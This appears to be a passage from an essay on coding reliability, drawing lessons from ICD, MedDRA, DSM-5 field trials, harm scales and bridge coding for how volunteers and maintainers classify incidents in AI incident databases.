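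*Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) follows a US hospital stay step by step. A doctor examines the patient, orders tests and writes down the diagnoses in words. After the patient leaves, a professional coder reads the record and turns the words into codes. The coder first picks the principal diagnosis, the condition chiefly responsible for the admission, and then adds the others. Software groups the codes to work out what the hospital will be paid.

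Errors can arise when the doctor describes the disease and when the coder assigns a code to that description. One doctor may describe a stroke as "intracerebral hemorrhage", which was code 431 in the ninth revision. Another may describe the same stroke as "cerebrovascular accident", which was code 436, and both are right. Even a coder who makes no mistakes will therefore give the patient a code that depends on the doctor's wording. Similarly, an AI incident's code can depend on which journalist covered it.

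### Diagnoses in the ICD

In a study that O'Malley and colleagues cite, 11 experienced coders reviewed 471 medical records, knowing that somebody would check their work. They differed on at least one item in more than half of the records. This is a strict measure of agreement because a record contains many items.

*Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany* (Winkler, Ott and Becher, 2009) tested only the step of turning the words on a death certificate into codes. Two official coding offices coded the same 372 certificates. They chose the same three-character code for 56 percent of the deaths and the same chapter, a broad group such as diseases of the circulatory system, for 78 percent, with a kappa of 0.69 for chapters.

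ICD-10 has 21 chapters, about as many as there are MIT subdomains. Professional coders using official rules scored about as well on these chapters as Jiao's team did on harm (0.73) and failure mode (0.67). A target of 0.90 for volunteers at an incident database is higher than what these coding offices achieved.

Agreement can be much higher with short texts and a short list of codes. *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses* describes two raters who applied 105 codes to brief notes by family doctors. Kappa was at least 0.81 for 69 of the codes and below 0.61 for eight.

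Researchers measure accuracy rather than agreement by comparing codes with better evidence, such as a full review of the patient's chart. A recent review of such studies, *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, found that codes were good at identifying patients without a given condition. The share of true cases that the codes identified varied widely, as did the share of coded cases that were correct. The reviewers judged that the evidence used to check the codes had a high risk of bias in 45 percent of the studies.

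Coders can miss most cases of a harm even when the text is clear. *A descriptive exploratory study of how admissions caused by medication-related harm are documented* covers 64 patients whose records confirmed that harm from medicines had put them in hospital. Only six received a code for that harm, so a count based on the codes would have missed nine in ten of these admissions. Of the other 58 patients, 33 had discharge letters that explicitly stated the harm, so clearer definitions would probably not have helped much.

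### Drug reactions in MedDRA

Companies that test drugs code patients' complaints with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, or MedDRA. A coder matches the doctor's wording to one of more than 77,000 lowest-level terms, according to *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials*. Each lowest-level term belongs to a "preferred term", which represents a single medical concept, and MedDRA groups preferred terms into organ systems.

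Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, looked for studies of whether two coders choose the same term, and found one. In that study, two experienced coders who were new to the MedDRA dictionary independently coded 260 events. They chose different preferred terms for 32 (12 percent), but differed on only about 5 percent at a higher level of the dictionary. Because MedDRA has thousands of terms, the coders would almost never match by chance, so kappa would be about 0.88.

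That is better than most results for AI incidents, but the coders had an easier task because each event was a short description of one complaint. A medical committee still judged 13 percent of the events to be inaccurately coded, including some that the coders had found easy.

A later paper, *The Utility of Different Data Standards to Document Adverse Drug Event Symptoms*, suggests that coders struggle because the terminology has gaps, patients' charts are missing facts and people interpret cases differently. In one example, two research assistants agreed that a patient had suffered a stroke, but one of the dictionaries had no term for it.

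Some MedDRA guidance makes coding more consistent but hides a harm. Under its manual, coders record "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration unless the text states that the purpose was suicide. Two coders can easily follow this rule and agree, but Schroll and colleagues point out that it makes suicide attempts much harder to find in drug trials. An AI codebook that allowed "malicious use" only when a news story stated the motive would likewise make deliberate abuse harder to find.

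### Severity of harm to patients

Hospitals also grade how badly an error hurt a patient. The US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) has an index that puts hazards, near misses and harm on one scale of nine categories, from A to I. Category A is a situation that could cause an error, B is an error that never reached the patient, and I is an error that may have contributed to a death. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, has a separate harm scale for safety incidents of all kinds.

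Korean nurses who applied the AHRQ scale agreed poorly. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* reports a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many raters, of 0.21 for the degree of harm and 0.28 for how long it lasted. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the levels, so these scores are not directly comparable with the weighted kappa of 0.31 in the MIT pilot. The study suggests that a lack of training caused the disagreement. If so, training might also make severity scores for AI incidents more consistent, but that would need testing.

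Deciding whether harm occurred at all can be just as hard. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors judged whether prisoners' records showed avoidable harm. Pairs of judgements matched in 92.9 percent of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12. If the doctors found harm at similar rates, both saw it in about 23 cases and only one did in about 245, so most cases of harm in such a count would depend on which doctor read the record.

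### Psychiatric diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials

The American Psychiatric Association tested DSM-5 before publishing it. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports on trials at 11 academic centres, where two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in the usual way. Neither knew the patient's earlier diagnoses. The researchers included extra patients with rarer disorders, then weighted the results to match each clinic's actual mix of patients.

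The table shows some of the adult diagnoses that more than one clinic tested.

| Diagnosis | Lowest kappa at a clinic | Highest kappa at a clinic | All clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
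| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

At the Houston clinic, kappa was 0.69 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.25 for major depression. Given how common each diagnosis was there, these values imply that two clinicians disagreed about PTSD in roughly 15 percent of patients and about major depression in roughly 35 percent.

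For three of the diagnoses in the table, the difference between clinics was too large to be due to chance. The clinics used the same written criteria, so their patients or clinicians must have differed in some way that affected the results. One team's kappa for an AI taxonomy may likewise be a poor predictor of another team's.

These scores also include disagreement that can arise when a patient tells the second clinician something the first never heard. Trials for DSM-IV often avoided this by having pairs of clinicians judge the same videotaped interview. Most incident studies similarly avoid it by giving coders the same articles. Coders who searched for their own articles would probably agree less.

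### The dispute over an acceptable kappa

The trial's designers expected results like those for other medical diagnoses in ordinary clinics, and argued beforehand that a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable. Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on DSM-III, and his colleagues objected in a letter since reposted as *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2018). They noted that one of the medical studies cited for comparison, on children's skin lesions, had called kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". They thought psychiatry would take a step backward if it accepted values that other fields considered unreliable.

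In the published results, the designers called 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable", 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and 0.60 to 0.79 "very good". By these labels, 14 of the 23 diagnoses were good or very good. David Kupfer, who led the work on DSM-5, told Psychiatric News (2012) that this showed clinicians were comfortable with the new criteria. By Krippendorff's thresholds, only two of the 15 adult diagnoses would be reliable enough for tentative conclusions, and none would be reliable enough for firm ones.

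Spitzer's side has the better argument about whether a score is good enough to use, because a kappa that is normal for medicine can still be too low for the purpose. But the designers have a good point about measurement. Trials with selected patients and highly trained interviewers produce scores that ordinary clinics will not match, and most people who reuse AI incident codes also work under ordinary conditions.

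In *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views, Florian Seemüller calls the low score for depression a very disappointing result for criteria that were already in DSM-IV. Years of use had evidently not made them reliable. Standard questions do not guarantee agreement either. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers asked 60 people standard questions twice, and kappa ranged from 0.30 for social anxiety to 0.90 for post-traumatic stress.

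### Inclusion notes and an index of terms

Many ICD categories have notes listing what belongs in them and which similar conditions belong elsewhere. There is good evidence that such rules change counts. ICD-10 at first counted a death as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate made clear that the vehicle had a motor. This rule cut the count of such deaths by 15 percent (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001, *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*). US officials then decided to assume a motor if the accident happened on a road, and the drop shrank to about 2 percent.

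AI codebooks need the same kind of notes. If a story describes a "fake video" of a politician without mentioning AI, coders must know whether to assume that AI made it. The American figures show how much such a note can matter, but not how much it raises agreement among coders. To measure that, researchers would have to give some coders the notes and others only the definitions.

The ICD also has an alphabetical index that matches the words doctors use to codes. MedDRA's lowest-level terms serve the same purpose. Schroll and colleagues note that MedDRA has no formal definitions, yet its two new users agreed on 88 percent of events. This suggests that a long list of synonyms can largely replace definitions when the text is short.

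An index is less useful when it offers too many choices. MedDRA has 11 preferred terms that could fit insomnia, and a sample of 315 terms from an older dictionary corresponded to 943 in MedDRA. Related reactions may therefore be scattered over several terms, each too rare to attract attention. An index for AI incidents could list "face swap" and "deepfake" under the same term, and could include a warning that the word "glitch" does not establish a technical cause.

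### Rules for choosing the main cause

On a death certificate, the doctor writes the immediate cause of death on the top line, what led to it on the next line, and so on. Coders normally take the lowest line filled in as the underlying cause, the condition or injury that started the chain. If a stroke led to pneumonia and the pneumonia killed the patient, they code the death as a stroke.

Jiao's team did roughly the opposite when it chose the most "proximal" failure. On a death certificate, the Kenwood High School case might read as follows:

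1. Armed police handcuffed a student,
2. because the principal reported a cancelled alert,
3. because software had mistaken a snack bag for a gun.

The lowest line gives "AI" as the cause, so every coder who sees this list should agree. But a different person filling in the form might add a fourth line, saying that the district had bought a system with very frequent false alarms, and the code would become "human". The rule therefore makes coders more consistent by leaving the hard judgement to the person who fills in the form. It also keeps the other causes on record.

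The German offices had international rules for choosing the underlying cause and still often chose different codes. In US hospitals, putting diagnoses in the wrong order may be the most common coding error, according to O'Malley and colleagues. Software can apply the rules identically every time, and US programs handled about 80 percent of the deaths from 1996. But the programs also repeated errors, including one in their decision tables that removed some deaths from the count for viral hepatitis.

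### Trained coders, audits and adjudicators

The American Health Information Management Association certifies coders at several levels. There is little evidence on whether certified coders do better, though it seems reasonable that they would. The 11 coders who often differed were all experienced. *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?* compared coders who handled many records with those who handled few, and full-time with part-time staff. The groups recorded similar numbers of diagnoses for most conditions, but this does not prove that the codes were right.

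An entrance test would be cheaper than certification. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* describes an online exam with 25 cases, which 685 people from 58 hospitals in China took after brief training in the newest revision, ICD-11. Two coders set the right answers beforehand, and a third settled their disagreements. Maintainers of an incident database could use such an exam to find volunteers who need more practice and questions that nearly everyone gets wrong.

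Hospitals check their codes by having someone recode a sample of records. In *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding*, a senior coder at a Malaysian hospital changed the main diagnosis in half the records and found errors in the secondary diagnoses of 81 percent. Kappa was 0.495 for main diagnoses and 0.108 for secondary ones. Codes for the contributing causes of AI incidents may be similarly unreliable, and measuring agreement only on the main cause would not reveal this.

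An audit is most useful when it also shows why codes are wrong. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, a later Malaysian study, found that 76 percent of main diagnoses were coded correctly and that accuracy was strongly linked to having a complete discharge summary. Improving discharge summaries might therefore raise accuracy more than improving coders' skills.

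Auditors also disagree with each other. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, reviewers in Tasmania judged 67 percent of codes accurate, but agreed on only 69 percent of judgements, with a kappa of 0.52. If one senior editor audits the codes in an incident database, the audit will measure how often the original codes differ from that editor's. A second auditor, working independently, would show how much of the difference is plain error.

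Central adjudication, in which one group makes the final decision on every case, removes differences between sites. Researchers pooling the statin trials recoded side effects with a single dictionary for this reason. But central adjudication also makes the counts depend on that one group's judgment. In the prison study, the central team and the family doctors agreed on only 69 percent of 335 cases. The doctors often reported harm where the team saw poor care that had hurt nobody. An incident database with central adjudicators should therefore publish the original codes alongside the adjudicated ones.

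### Causality scales

Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction can use a points scale that Cláudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. Its ten questions include whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped, whether it returned when they restarted, and whether something else could explain it. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful".

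This method has the most direct supporting evidence. Six raters judged 63 suspected reactions, first with only the definitions of the four categories and later with the scale. Agreement between pairs of raters rose from 38–63 percent to 83–92 percent. The same people judged the same cases both times, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

A version of Naranjo's scale for AI incidents could ask whether the harm followed the system's output, whether it stopped when the operator switched the system off, whether similar inputs produced it again, and whether it would have happened anyway. But unanswered questions score zero, and most news stories would contain only enough information to answer the first question, which is worth two points on Naranjo's scale. Most incidents would therefore be rated "possible", and coders would agree very well without learning much about the cause.

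### Bridge coding, from ICD-9 to ICD-10

In 1999, the United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for coding deaths, and the number of deaths recorded as influenza and pneumonia fell 31 percent, from 91,871 to 63,686. To find out how much of the drop was real, the National Center for Health Statistics used ICD-10 to recode deaths from 1996 that it had already coded under ICD-9. Anderson and colleagues had results for 1,852,671 deaths, 80 percent of that year's total.

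For each cause $i$, they divided the number of deaths under the new revision by the number under the old one:

$$C_i = \frac{D_{i,\text{ICD-10}}}{D_{i,\text{ICD-9}}}$$

This is the comparability ratio. For influenza and pneumonia it was 0.6982, so ICD-10 assigned about 30 percent fewer of the same deaths to that cause. Multiplying the 1998 count by the ratio gives the number to expect if coders had already been using ICD-10:

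$$91{,}871 \times 0.6982 = 64{,}144$$

The 1999 count of 63,686 is only 0.7 percent lower. Almost all of the fall came from one rule change, which had coders treat pneumonia as the result of many more conditions than before. They then counted deaths formerly assigned to pneumonia under heart disease, stroke, cancer and other causes.

A category can have a ratio near 1 even when the cases in it have changed. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, but many deaths entered the category and many others left it. Anyone who studies individual cases needs a table showing how they moved between categories.

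The ratio can also go out of date. For Alzheimer's disease it was 1.55, because ICD-10 counts any mention of Alzheimer's, whereas ICD-9 put vaguer wording such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia. Doctors increasingly used the vaguer wording after 1996, and by 1998 the ratio was probably at least 1.69. Anyone who used the published 1.55 would have seen a rise in Alzheimer's deaths that came partly from the new codes.

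A ratio calculated for one country also can't be applied to another. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* explains that ratios differ between countries, probably because doctors report causes of death differently and coders interpret the rules differently. Similarly, two AI incident databases that use the same taxonomy but different news sources would each need their own ratio.

### Joining the trends of a revised AI taxonomy

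The same method would work when a database adopts a new edition of its taxonomy, such as the MIT edition with a subdomain for interactions between AI systems. In an example with invented numbers, coders take 300 random incidents from year 1, already coded under the old edition, and code them again under the new one.

| "Lack of capability or robustness" | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Old edition | 75 |
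| New edition | 60 |
| In the category under both | 56 |
| Left the category | 19 |
| Entered the category | 4 |

The ratio is 60 divided by 75, or 0.80. Because the same incidents appear in both counts, its uncertainty depends on how many moved. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{19 + 4}{75 \times 60}} = 0.07$$

which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.70 to 0.92.

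The category holds 150 incidents in year 2, the last under the old edition, and 126 in year 3, the first under the new one, so the published counts show a fall of 16 percent. Multiplying 150 by 0.80 gives 120 comparable incidents in year 2, which makes the estimated change a rise of about 5 percent. Given the interval, the change could be anything from a fall of 9 percent to a rise of 21 percent. The maintainers can rule out the 16 percent fall, but they cannot tell whether the category grew.

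Small categories need far more double coding. *Pediatric complex chronic conditions classification system version 2* includes a category with six deaths under each revision. The ratio of the two counts is 1, with a published interval of 0.32 to 3.10. That interval is probably too wide, because it treats the counts as if they came from separate groups of deaths. Even so, six cases are too few to connect a trend across the two revisions.

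People who recode an AI incident may change its category even if the definitions stay the same. The American study mostly avoided this problem because software did most of its coding. To separate such changes from those caused by the new definitions, some of the coders should recode their incidents under the *old* edition. If 10 of 75 incidents leave the category in that test, the new taxonomy probably didn't cause about half of the 19 departures in the table.

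The sample must also include difficult cases. The American study left out many of the deaths that its software had rejected, and *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* warns that similar omissions could have affected the ratios in Canada and Italy. Ratios are unnecessary if the database is small enough for a language model to recode completely and people check a sample from every year.

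### What does not carry over

O'Malley and colleagues expect ICD codes to be most accurate when a disease has a clear definition and observable signs, well-qualified doctors document it, experienced coders see the full record, and the code is not new. AI incidents rarely meet any of these conditions. A hospital coder has test results, notes and a discharge summary, and is expected to contact the doctor if the diagnosis is unclear, whereas an incident coder may have only three articles based on the same press release.

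Coding conventions help most when the reports are good. An incident database could therefore use detailed cause codes only for incidents with a court ruling, an official inquiry or the operator's own records, and broad codes for the rest.

The ICD also changes slowly. The United States needed a team of specialists and more than seven years to introduce ICD-10. An AI taxonomy has to change much faster, so bridge coding matters more for AI than for deaths.

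Finally, payment can depend on medical codes. According to O'Malley and colleagues, changing a code from urinary tract infection to septicemia, a more serious diagnosis, could raise a hospital's payment by more than $2,000. Drug makers have the opposite incentive, to make harms look less serious. In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, patients with suicidal tendencies were coded under "emotional lability", apparently deliberately, according to Schroll and colleagues. A company that classifies its own AI incidents for a regulator has the same incentive as the drug maker. The best check is for an outsider to recode a sample from the original logs.

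Hospitals' income depends on the codes they assign, which gives them a reason to distort codes but also to pay for trained coders and audits. Volunteers at a public incident database don't have this reason to distort codes, but the database would need another source of funding for trained coders and audits.
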